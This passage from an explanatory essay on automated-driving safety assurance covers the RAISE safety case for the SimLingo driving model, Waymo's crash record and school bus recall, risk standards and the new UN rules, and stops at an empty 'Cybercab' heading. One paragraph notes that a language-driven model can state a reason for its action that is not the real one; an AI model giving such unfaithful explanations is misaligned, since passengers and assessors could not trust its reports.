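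ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers and assessors a common list of questions, such as how a company specified its data and what it would do if conditions changed in service. But it sets no general error rate for pedestrian detectors, and no single number could suit both a warning light and a robotaxi. The developer still has to choose the measures, justify the limits and argue that the evidence is sufficient. Borg and colleagues found the same with SOTIF and AMLAS, which specify the kinds of evidence to provide but leave the details to the developer. A company could follow the new specification and still adopt an unjustified figure of 93 per cent, though an assessor would have better grounds for challenging it.

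### SimLingo and spoken instructions

SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, a single model that combines camera images and language and outputs driving actions. It drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and can comment on what it is doing. A user can also give it instructions, for example to turn, overtake or reverse.

An instruction can be safe in one situation and deadly in another. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park and dangerous if a child is standing behind the car. Yu and colleagues argue that earlier methods for building safety cases do not cover this hazard. Their own method, called RAISE, begins with the kind of hazard analysis that car makers already use:

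1. List what the system should do. For SimLingo they list five functions, such as processing camera information, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.
2. Describe how each function could fail.
3. List the situations in which the failure could occur. They use nine, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing.
4. Rate each resulting hazard by its severity, its likelihood and how well someone could control it.
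5. Set a safety goal for each of the most important hazards.

They then add "safe events", which describe the expected result when the system follows a harmless instruction. Ordinary hazard analysis leaves these out because nothing goes wrong in them.

The safety argument starts from the claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe. It limits this claim to the model running in CARLA with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The argument then divides the claim into smaller ones, including that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe instructions. For each of these two claims, Yu and colleagues provide a reusable template, or pattern, that divides the claim by driving situation. One branch might be the claim that the system rejects a dangerous instruction at an intersection. The last step is to find evidence in the system's documentation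 for every branch.

The templates are useful as a checklist, because a developer who had tested dangerous instructions at intersections but not while reversing would see an empty branch. However, they do not supply the evidence, and the paper does not measure how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction. SMIRK's safety case at least gives numbers that a reader can dispute. Yu and colleagues present their work as an initial approach and leave several problems for later, including ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, contradictions between different inputs, and uncertainty in the model. They also plan to try the method on other driving models. Leaving out ambiguous instructions is a serious omission, because people rarely describe the circumstances fully when they give orders.

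The analysis also gives too little weight to accepting safe instructions. Yu and colleagues justify accepting them partly by the need to reach the destination without too many of the simulator's penalty points. They give safe events no risk rating because they consider such events harmless. But a passenger may shout "stop" because she has seen a cyclist the model has missed. Ignoring that instruction could kill someone, so failing to accept a safe instruction needs a severity rating as much as failing to reject a dangerous one.

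The two claims also share a weakness, because the same model perceives the scene and evaluates the instruction. If SimLingo fails to detect a child behind the car, it has no basis for rejecting an instruction to reverse. The ability to reject instructions therefore offers little protection against perception errors.

### Driving without a separate perception part

SMIRK's requirements apply to a component with one defined task, so an engineer can check whether the network detected a pedestrian and how far its estimate was from her true position. A purely end-to-end model may not produce a list of detected pedestrians to check. Testers can see that the car failed to brake, but they cannot easily tell whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted that she would stop or misestimated the car's speed. A correct action can be equally hard to interpret, since the car may have slowed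 for a bend rather than for the pedestrian.

Separate parts also make faults easier to find and fix after a crash. In Tempe, investigators could see from the recorded classifications that Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg and discarding her earlier positions. Uber could correct the tracking without retraining the classifier. With one learned model, engineers would probably have to add training examples and retest the whole model, because retraining could change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

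Supporters of end-to-end driving reply that separate parts also cause problems, because engineers have to decide in advance what the perception part passes on, and anything that does not fit their categories is lost. The Tempe crash supports their argument, since Uber's software predicted Herzberg's path from a category that did not suit a person pushing a bicycle. A single model can learn to use whatever information improves its driving, such as a pedestrian's posture or glance. It would not have needed to choose between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", though whether it would have saved Herzberg is unknown.

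Yu and colleagues add that models with language can follow instructions flexibly and explain their decisions, which can help passengers understand the car and feel safer. They also point to good results on the CARLA Leaderboard, a benchmark that tests driving models on set routes in varied traffic and weather. These results are evidence of driving ability, but the benchmark has the same limits as SMIRK's simulator. The explanations also need evidence, because a model can produce the sentence "I am slowing down for the pedestrian" even if the pedestrian is not the reason it slowed. Testers could remove the pedestrian from the scene and check whether both the sentence and the action change.

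Methods for assuring such models are still at an early stage. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) excluded end-to-end learning from its proposals. Much of the later work that Yu and colleagues cite still deals with individual components. One 2025 study, for example, used language models to draft a safety case for the component of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts the paths of other road users. That component has a defined output, which testers can compare with the paths the road users actually took.

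Developers can partly restore what an end-to-end design removes. They can train the model to output detected objects as well as driving actions, which gives testers something to measure, although the actions may not depend on those outputs. They can also add a runtime monitor of the kind Rushby proposes to check that the road ahead is clear. But if that monitor used a trained network to detect obstacles, its developers would need to answer the same questions about data, limits and missed images that SMIRK's safety case leaves open.

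## Waymo: what a driving record can and cannot show

SMIRK and SimLingo have driven only in simulators. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles on real roads without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough to compare it statistically with human drivers on the more common kinds of crash. Deaths are much rarer, so measuring their rate requires far more miles.

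### How many miles without a death

Suppose that a fleet has a constant average rate of r deaths per mile and that the deaths are independent of each other. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the probability of no deaths at all is

P(0) = e^(−rn).

If the fleet has in fact driven n miles without a death, a high value of r becomes implausible. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

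e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n.

The fleet therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one death per 100 million miles. That target is close to the human average in the US, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014.

If one death occurs, the fleet needs 474 million miles instead of 300 million. The relevant probability becomes that of at most one death, e^(−rn)(1 + rn), which falls to 0.05 when rn is about 4.74. Two deaths raise the requirement to 630 million miles and three to 775 million.

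A fleet can also be safer than the target and still fail the original test. If its true rate is half the target, it will average 1.5 deaths in 300 million miles, and the chance of none is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before putting them into service.

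Waymo's fleet is now much larger than the one they imagined. It drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would take about 18 months to drive 300 million. But the fleet drives those miles in public service, so Waymo gets the evidence after the decision to deploy that it was meant to support.

Two papers from 1993 had already described this limit for critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered targets as strict as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate takes 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies under test at once. They argued that redundancy does not reduce the testing needed, because engineers would need just as much to establish that the redundant versions fail independently.

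Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record allows an observer to predict. If the observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance of s further failure-free hours after t failure-free hours is

t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a clean record supports only modest confidence about an equally long future period. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design.

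Road traffic is an easier case than aircraft software. At 25 mph, one death per 100 million miles is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 250 times as lenient as the 10⁻⁹ per hour for aircraft software. A large fleet could just about drive enough miles to measure its death rate, provided that the fleet stays the same while it accumulates them.

### The published comparison

Waymo publishes its crash record on a regularly updated web page. The edition with data to June 2026 covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes every crash of a given type, regardless of fault, and compares the total with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences on the page.

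| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These differences are too large to be chance. The smallest count, three serious crashes, is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, assuming a Poisson distribution. If the human figure of 58 is right, even that range implies a reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent.

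The uncertainty in the human crash rate is harder to express. Waymo's researchers take human crashes from police records in the counties where the cars operate, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. These adjustments matter because risk varies so much by place. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

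They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous compared with one crash in 200 miles. Nationally, the two ways of counting give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

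The largest adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. On its page, Waymo raises the benchmark using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent, compared with 82 with it. But Waymo's claim in a September 2026 post that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries depends on the correction. Without it, the difference is about 513 crashes, so 841 is an estimate, not a minimum. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two main outcomes, serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons somewhat unfavourable to Waymo.

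### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. It counts fatal crashes under "serious injury or worse", and the summary does not show how many of the three were fatal. If none were, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes would be 3/271.3 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is the bottom of the human range. If one was, the bound would be 1.7, above the range.

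Even this comparison is loose, because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.

A 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, but does not determine the size of that reduction. Some types of crash are more likely to kill someone than others, and Waymo has not improved on all types equally. It had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 241 that human drivers would have had. For head-on crashes, the numbers were 9 and 13, which are too close to establish any improvement.

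Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about speeding and drunk driving, which cause many of those deaths. The simulation cannot cover deaths that automated cars might cause in new ways, as in Tempe, because it starts from crashes that humans had.

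### Disputed points in the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired, looking at a phone or driving old cars. Waymo replies that the comparison is with the traffic its service joins, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, partly answers the point about old cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference.

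Taxi drivers might be a fairer comparison still. Waymo says that no public data cover them across a wide range of outcomes.

Robotaxis also drive empty between trips, which can lower their injury counts because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were 95 per cent below the benchmark. This is a good answer for severe impacts but a weaker one for minor injuries, which often happen without an airbag deploying.

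Waymo's record is weakest on rear-end collisions. Its cars had 88 that caused injury, against an expected 169, and these make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. The page does not show how often the Waymo car was in front, or whether it had braked unnecessarily. The count also excludes crashes that a Waymo car provokes without making contact. The same is true for human drivers, because police data leave out vehicles that were not hit.

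The results apply to the roads on which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that these are all urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. Waymo limits the comparison to surface streets because it has few freeway miles, and notes that its five areas get no appreciable snow. Readers can use the figures with some confidence to judge the cars' safety in Phoenix, but they provide little evidence about driving in heavy snow.

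Waymo's own researchers wrote most of the studies. The latest peer-reviewed one in the series, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Later editions of the web page use the same methods, but about four-fifths of the total miles were driven after the period that study covers. However, the crash reports go to NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

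Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made their own count from the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies. They judged that only 22 per cent would have met the usual threshold for a police report. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* attributes 64 of these to Waymo's driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Its results also agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell most.

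Both studies still depend on reports that the companies write. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash left out the dragging, and no reanalysis could have recovered it. A similar omission would be less damaging to these studies, because they count injury crashes even when the descriptions are poor. Concealment could explain Waymo's results only if the company had hidden hundreds of injury crashes that involved other people, their insurers and often the police.

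### A school bus with its stop arm out

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted the arm. Waymo noticed the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known result of a software fault. It describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

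1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. A separate feature checked whether the car was obstructing a priority vehicle. School buses and public buses both count as priority vehicles.
3. New software had changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do. It sometimes concluded that the car was in the bus's way.
4. The car drove on in order to clear the way.

The feature in the second step had existed before the fault without causing this behaviour. The new prediction method arrived with a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Each part had a sensible purpose, and the danger came from their combination. The recall report does not state whether the prediction method was a learned component. Either way, an assessor could have questioned the priority given to clearing the way over waiting.

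NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was still crossing the street.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company decided on 30 October to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then wrote to ask whether Waymo would stop driving at school times, as the Austin district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The cars already had the new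 software, so the recall formally recorded the defect and required no further repair.

Waymo knew of no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last from 14 November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 recorded violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Either many of these violations led to no citation, or some had another cause.

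### After the fix

In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) reports that Austin's count of violations had reached 23 by late January and that some of these came after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If the earliest of these dates from May, a fault introduced in the August software cannot explain it.

One later incident certainly had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin met a bus on the morning of 12 January. The car stopped correctly, before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

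The November correction had addressed one way of reaching the hazard, but this incident reached it another way. After Cruise's crash, waiting for a remote human looked like an easy safeguard. In Austin the car did wait, and the remote human made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. That suggests the site or local habits may have contributed, but it does not excuse the system, which had sent the right query and could have stayed stopped.

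The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

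Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software correction, but the incident rate may still have fallen, because the fleet drove many more miles afterwards. The faulty software was widespread for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave. In the first half of 2026 alone, the fleet covered around 100 million. With invented counts of 20 incidents before the correction and 30 after it, 60 per cent would have come afterwards, yet the rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.3 per million miles. Judging the correction requires the real counts, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is hidden. A lower rate would show that the correction helped, but not that Waymo had solved the problem.

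### Why the average hardly moves

None of the known violations caused a collision, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics at all. Even if one eventually did, the statistics would barely change. The overall crash rate is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ,

where each w is the share of driving that a situation takes up and each r is the crash rate in that situation. Stopped school buses make up a tiny share, so r can be very high for them while R stays low.

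Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 5,000 encounters a week, that the car illegally passes the bus in one out of 1,000, and that one in 1,000 of those violations injures a child. The cars would then break the law five times a week and injure a child about once in four years. At its present mileage and crash rate, the fleet would have more than 500 other injury crashes in those four years, so the child's injury would add less than 0.2 per cent to the total.

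So Waymo's cars can have prevented hundreds of injuries and still have a serious defect. The people who benefit are partly different from the people at risk, since a child who waits at the same stop every morning faces the same hazard repeatedly. The failure is also more systematic than a human one. When one driver ignores a stop arm, other drivers do not become more likely to do so, but every car with the faulty release had the same fault. Shared software also let Waymo correct more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and 3,000 human drivers could not be retrained that quickly.

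### Four standards of acceptable risk

Judging whether this record is good enough requires a standard from outside the record. Waymo accepts this, and on its page it describes the crash comparison as a check made after deployment. It leaves the claim that the cars are safe enough to its safety case, whose goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Burton and McDermid attribute part of the uncertainty about specifications to different groups defining tolerable risk differently. Four definitions of tolerable risk are in common use.

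**Better than human drivers on balance.** This standard requires total harm to fall. Waymo's injury record meets it in the five areas, even with the school bus incidents counted. Supporters can point out that delaying deployment also leads to deaths, and RAND researchers have modelled cases in which deploying a slightly safer system early prevents more harm than waiting for a much safer one.

Comparing a Waymo car with a human driver depends on which human is chosen. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its own model an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph. The model describes how quickly a driver reacts, but a careful parent who saw children and a crossing guard might already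 have been driving at 10 mph. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

**At least as good as the system replaced.** French railway engineers call this principle GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest an equivalent rule for learned components, with either older technology or human performance as the reference. For a robotaxi, the system replaced might be a taxi with a professional driver, who could be safer than the average motorist. Because the comparison is overall, the principle again allows a new hazard if other hazards are reduced enough.

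The British principle that risk should be **as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle applies to each hazard separately, so a good average safety record doesn't exempt the operator. Applied to the Austin school district's request that Waymo stop driving at school times, the test would be whether the cost of stopping is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

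Agreeing would lead to some injuries. In Austin, Waymo's cars covered about 5.3 million miles from April to June 2026, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.25. If a quarter of that driving falls in school hours and average human drivers replaced all of that quarter, withdrawing the cars at those times would lead to about ten more injury crashes over a 36-week school year. ALARP might therefore not require a withdrawal, but it would still require measures with smaller drawbacks, such as having two remote assistants agree before a car passes any stopped school bus.

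EU rules from 2022 mention an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This limit does not depend on how well people drive, and it is stricter than the US human average, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 mph. At that speed, Waymo's miles amount to about 11 million hours. Even with no deaths in those hours, the upper bound on the death rate would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly three times the limit. Waymo would need about 750 million miles without a death to show by driving alone that it meets the limit.

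The same record therefore meets one standard, doesn't settle whether Waymo meets another, and is only partly relevant to a third. For the school buses, Waymo applied a stricter standard than the human average. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still chose to recall the software.

### New software and old miles

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Strictly, each release is a new system, so the count of miles starts again. Even if Waymo had used a single version from April to June 2026 and nobody had died, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be 3/51 million per mile, or 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, several times the human rate.

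Pooling crash data from all software versions can hide a bad one. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles with good software and then 20 million with a release that crashes twice as often. The pooled crash rate rises by only 7 per cent. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, as in studies that combine several manufacturers' emergency brakes, and that it evaluates every new release before use. Pooling is sound for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but a passenger who books a ride tomorrow needs to know how safe the current release is. If Waymo evaluates every release before use, then the August 2025 release went into use after such an evaluation.

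Discarding the old miles with each release would still lose useful information. Most of the software stays the same between releases, and engineers can replay earlier encounters in simulation to see where the new version behaves differently. The old miles deserve more weight when engineers can show convincingly that a change has limited effects. The school bus fault shows that this can be hard, because a change to prediction altered how the car handled an entirely different rule. It is even harder to show for a retrained network.

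The surroundings change too. Dong and colleagues treat reliability as relative to an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. A new city changes the profile even if the software stays the same. Hospitals encountered this kind of distribution shift with the sepsis model. In July 2026, Waymo announced that driverless operation would soon begin in Denver, where it snows every winter, and that it was adapting its newer sixth-generation system to another model of car. The five-city record is relevant to both changes, but it cannot establish how the cars will perform after them.

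### What field monitoring can recover

After a release, Waymo can detect changes in the rate of frequent events long before changes in the rate of rare ones. At 3.9 million miles a week, six weeks of driving would bring about 16 injury crashes at the usual rate. If a new release doubled that rate, there would be about 32, and Waymo would very probably detect the change. The expected number of serious crashes in the same six weeks is about 0.26. If the release doubled that rate too, the expected number would rise to about 0.52, an increase nobody could distinguish from chance.

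The rule of three also works for events that come before a crash, which are even more frequent. With 5,000 school bus encounters a week, Waymo would need only six weeks without a violation to show that the violation rate is below one in 10,000 encounters. This is practical because the cars meet school buses so often, whereas the same calculation for deaths requires 300 million miles.

The drawback is that someone has to choose which events to count, which requires already knowing the hazard. The events may also be only weakly linked to harm. For example, a release that brakes earlier might produce more hard braking but fewer injuries, so an alarm based on hard braking would go off even though safety had improved.

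Monitoring also fails when it makes the same mistakes as the system it monitors. On 12 January the remote assistant told the car that the bus had no active signals. An automatic search of the car's records for buses with active signals could have missed the event for the same reason the car drove on. The cameras on the Austin buses, which did not depend on Waymo's view of the scene, recorded the event. Independent observers like these are valuable even in small numbers, but few hazards carry cameras.

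Once monitoring has found a problem, the operator can narrow the operational design domain before a full solution exists. Waymo did this twice in 2026. Its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so by 20 April it had tightened the weather limits and updated its maps, while NHTSA recorded the final remedy as still under development. The cars could also enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA's recall notice for that problem. Such limits don't require a correct diagnosis of the software, but the operator must be able to tell where the dangerous condition is likely to occur.

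## The UN regulation on automated driving and the Cybercab audit

Governments have traditionally regulated car safety with fixed tests. Under the US brake standard, for example, a car travelling at 100 km/h has to stop within 70 metres. A brake that passes will work much the same way on other dry roads, so regulators can learn a lot from one test. They learn less from a fixed test of automated driving, because a car that stops for a dummy on a test track may not stop for a woman pushing a bicycle, and a manufacturer that knows the test can tune its software to pass it.

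In 2026, members of a UN forum agreed on rules that require a manufacturer to argue that its automated driving system is safe and to let an authority review the argument. The United States voted for the rules, but it still lets manufacturers certify their own cars against standards that assume a human driver. In September, Tesla used self-certification to start a taxi service with a car that has no pedals or steering wheel.

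### What the UN forum adopted

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is part of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. On 24 June 2026 it held two votes on identical sets of rules, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. The two sets differ in legal force:

- UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including Japan and EU countries. Once one of them has approved a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks.
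- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law, and countries do not have to recognise each other's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 has not yet taken effect. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. Otherwise it enters into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it from that date. That many objections are unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour.

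The United States has more freedom. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory should start a process to adopt some or all of the template and give written reasons if it cannot. The Straits Times article *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the agency to finish its first standards for automated driving before President Trump leaves office.

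The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, from a motorway system that lets the driver look away until she has to take over to a robotaxi with no driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, such a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules do not translate this into a single number. Draft guidance lets each manufacturer choose how to define the competent and careful driver and how to make the comparison, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the guidance presumes no approach to be better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement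 using quite different definitions of that driver.

### What the required steps add to a fixed test

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, meaning the people, procedures and records it uses to control risk from development until the last car leaves service. A track test does not evaluate this system. Uber's self-driving group had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager before the Tempe crash, and an auditor could have discovered that in a day without reading any code.

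Auditors can check that procedures exist more easily than they can check that the procedures work. Two UNECE proposals from July 2026, summarised by the website GlobalAutoRegs (2026), illustrate this. One would change guidance about "effective communication channels" so that it refers only to whether such channels exist. The other would drop an expectation that companies develop their staff's competence and focus on whether they have training plans. The narrower wording is easier to audit fairly, but it could miss a problem like Uber's, where there was a rule against using phones but hardly anyone enforced it.

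The safety case comes next, and the approval authority reviews it (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Its advantage over a test is that the manufacturer has to explain why the test results apply to the road. An assessor who asked where SMIRK's limit of 93 per cent came from, for example, would have learned that nobody had connected it to a rate of injury.

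No assessor can check everything in a large safety case. Suppose a safety case cites 2,000 documents, 20 of which contain a serious error (the numbers are invented). An assessor who reads 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. For a 95 per cent chance, she would have to read about 280, and she would still have to recognise the error. Good assessors improve these odds by choosing the documents that matter most, such as those on pedestrians at night, and by following one hazard all the way to its evidence.

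The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation covers far more situations than a track, but only a comparison with real driving can show whether the simulator is accurate. The rules therefore require manufacturers to demonstrate that their test methods are credible. An assessor can check this by picking a simulated scenario, having the manufacturer repeat it on a track, and comparing the results. SMIRK's developers could not have passed this check, because they ran their system only in simulation. Authorities also audit whether the manufacturer's list of scenarios covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, which in a city would include people crossing outside a crosswalk.

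Road tests add real traffic, but an assessor is unlikely to see rare failures during them. If a car illegally passes one in 1,000 stopped school buses and meets 20 of them during the test, there is a 98 per cent chance that it will behave correctly every time.

The remaining steps take place after approval. The car has to record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer has to monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events. Monitoring can reveal situations that nobody thought to test for before sale.

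The difficulty is choosing what to monitor. In October the European Commission presented research on indicators that could warn of danger before anyone is hurt. The research used recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.83. These are good results, though a short distance is to be expected just before a crash. Neither indicator would have flagged a Waymo car that drove past a school bus at a normal distance from everything around it.

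### What the UN rules leave open

The British government has found that the regulation's assessment section has no provision for some requirements and includes provisions that match no requirement. Official guidance should help authorities interpret the regulation, but the forum plans to adopt that guidance in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect. Until then, manufacturers and authorities will presumably use the draft guidance.

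A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Its list includes remote assistance, priority vehicles and how large a software update must be to trigger a new assessment. All three played a part in Waymo's school bus violations. Britain has suggested considering new requirements for what a car does when it expects remote support and does not receive it. The car in Austin faced a separate hazard, because it received an answer that was wrong.

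End-to-end driving models are also on the list. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's research on safe autonomy, praises the rules for setting uniform requirements without favouring a technology. Japan's paper for the October meeting suggests that this neutrality has limits. It lists three concerns about end-to-end models: how they reach a decision is mostly hidden, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes identifying the problems before deciding whether such models need their own requirements.

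The Netherlands prefers to regulate the organisation, and proposed an "AI management system" that would cover how a company handles data, trains models and controls changes. Each model update would then not need a new approval, so the manufacturer would in effect certify its own updates within a system of prior approval. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025, which went into use despite the company's own checks, is a reason for caution.

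### American self-certification

In the United States, a manufacturer declares that a new car meets every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard and can then sell it without NHTSA's prior approval. NHTSA can test cars and question manufacturers afterwards, and it can order a recall if a car violates a standard or has a safety defect. A manufacturer may not declare compliance if it has reason to know that the declaration is false or misleading in an important respect.

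Engineers wrote many of these standards around the hardware of the 1970s and 1980s, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) acknowledges. The standards are designed for a person in the front seat who watches the road and operates the controls by hand and foot. Under the brake standard, for example, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". According to its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025), NHTSA has studied how 81 of the standards apply to unconventional vehicles such as driverless cars. It has since begun eight sets of rule changes, on subjects such as brake pedals, windscreen wipers and mirrors, but the old standards remain in force until it finishes.

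A manufacturer whose car cannot meet a standard can apply for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal rules. One ground is that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The exemption covers at most 2,500 cars a year.

### The Cybercab

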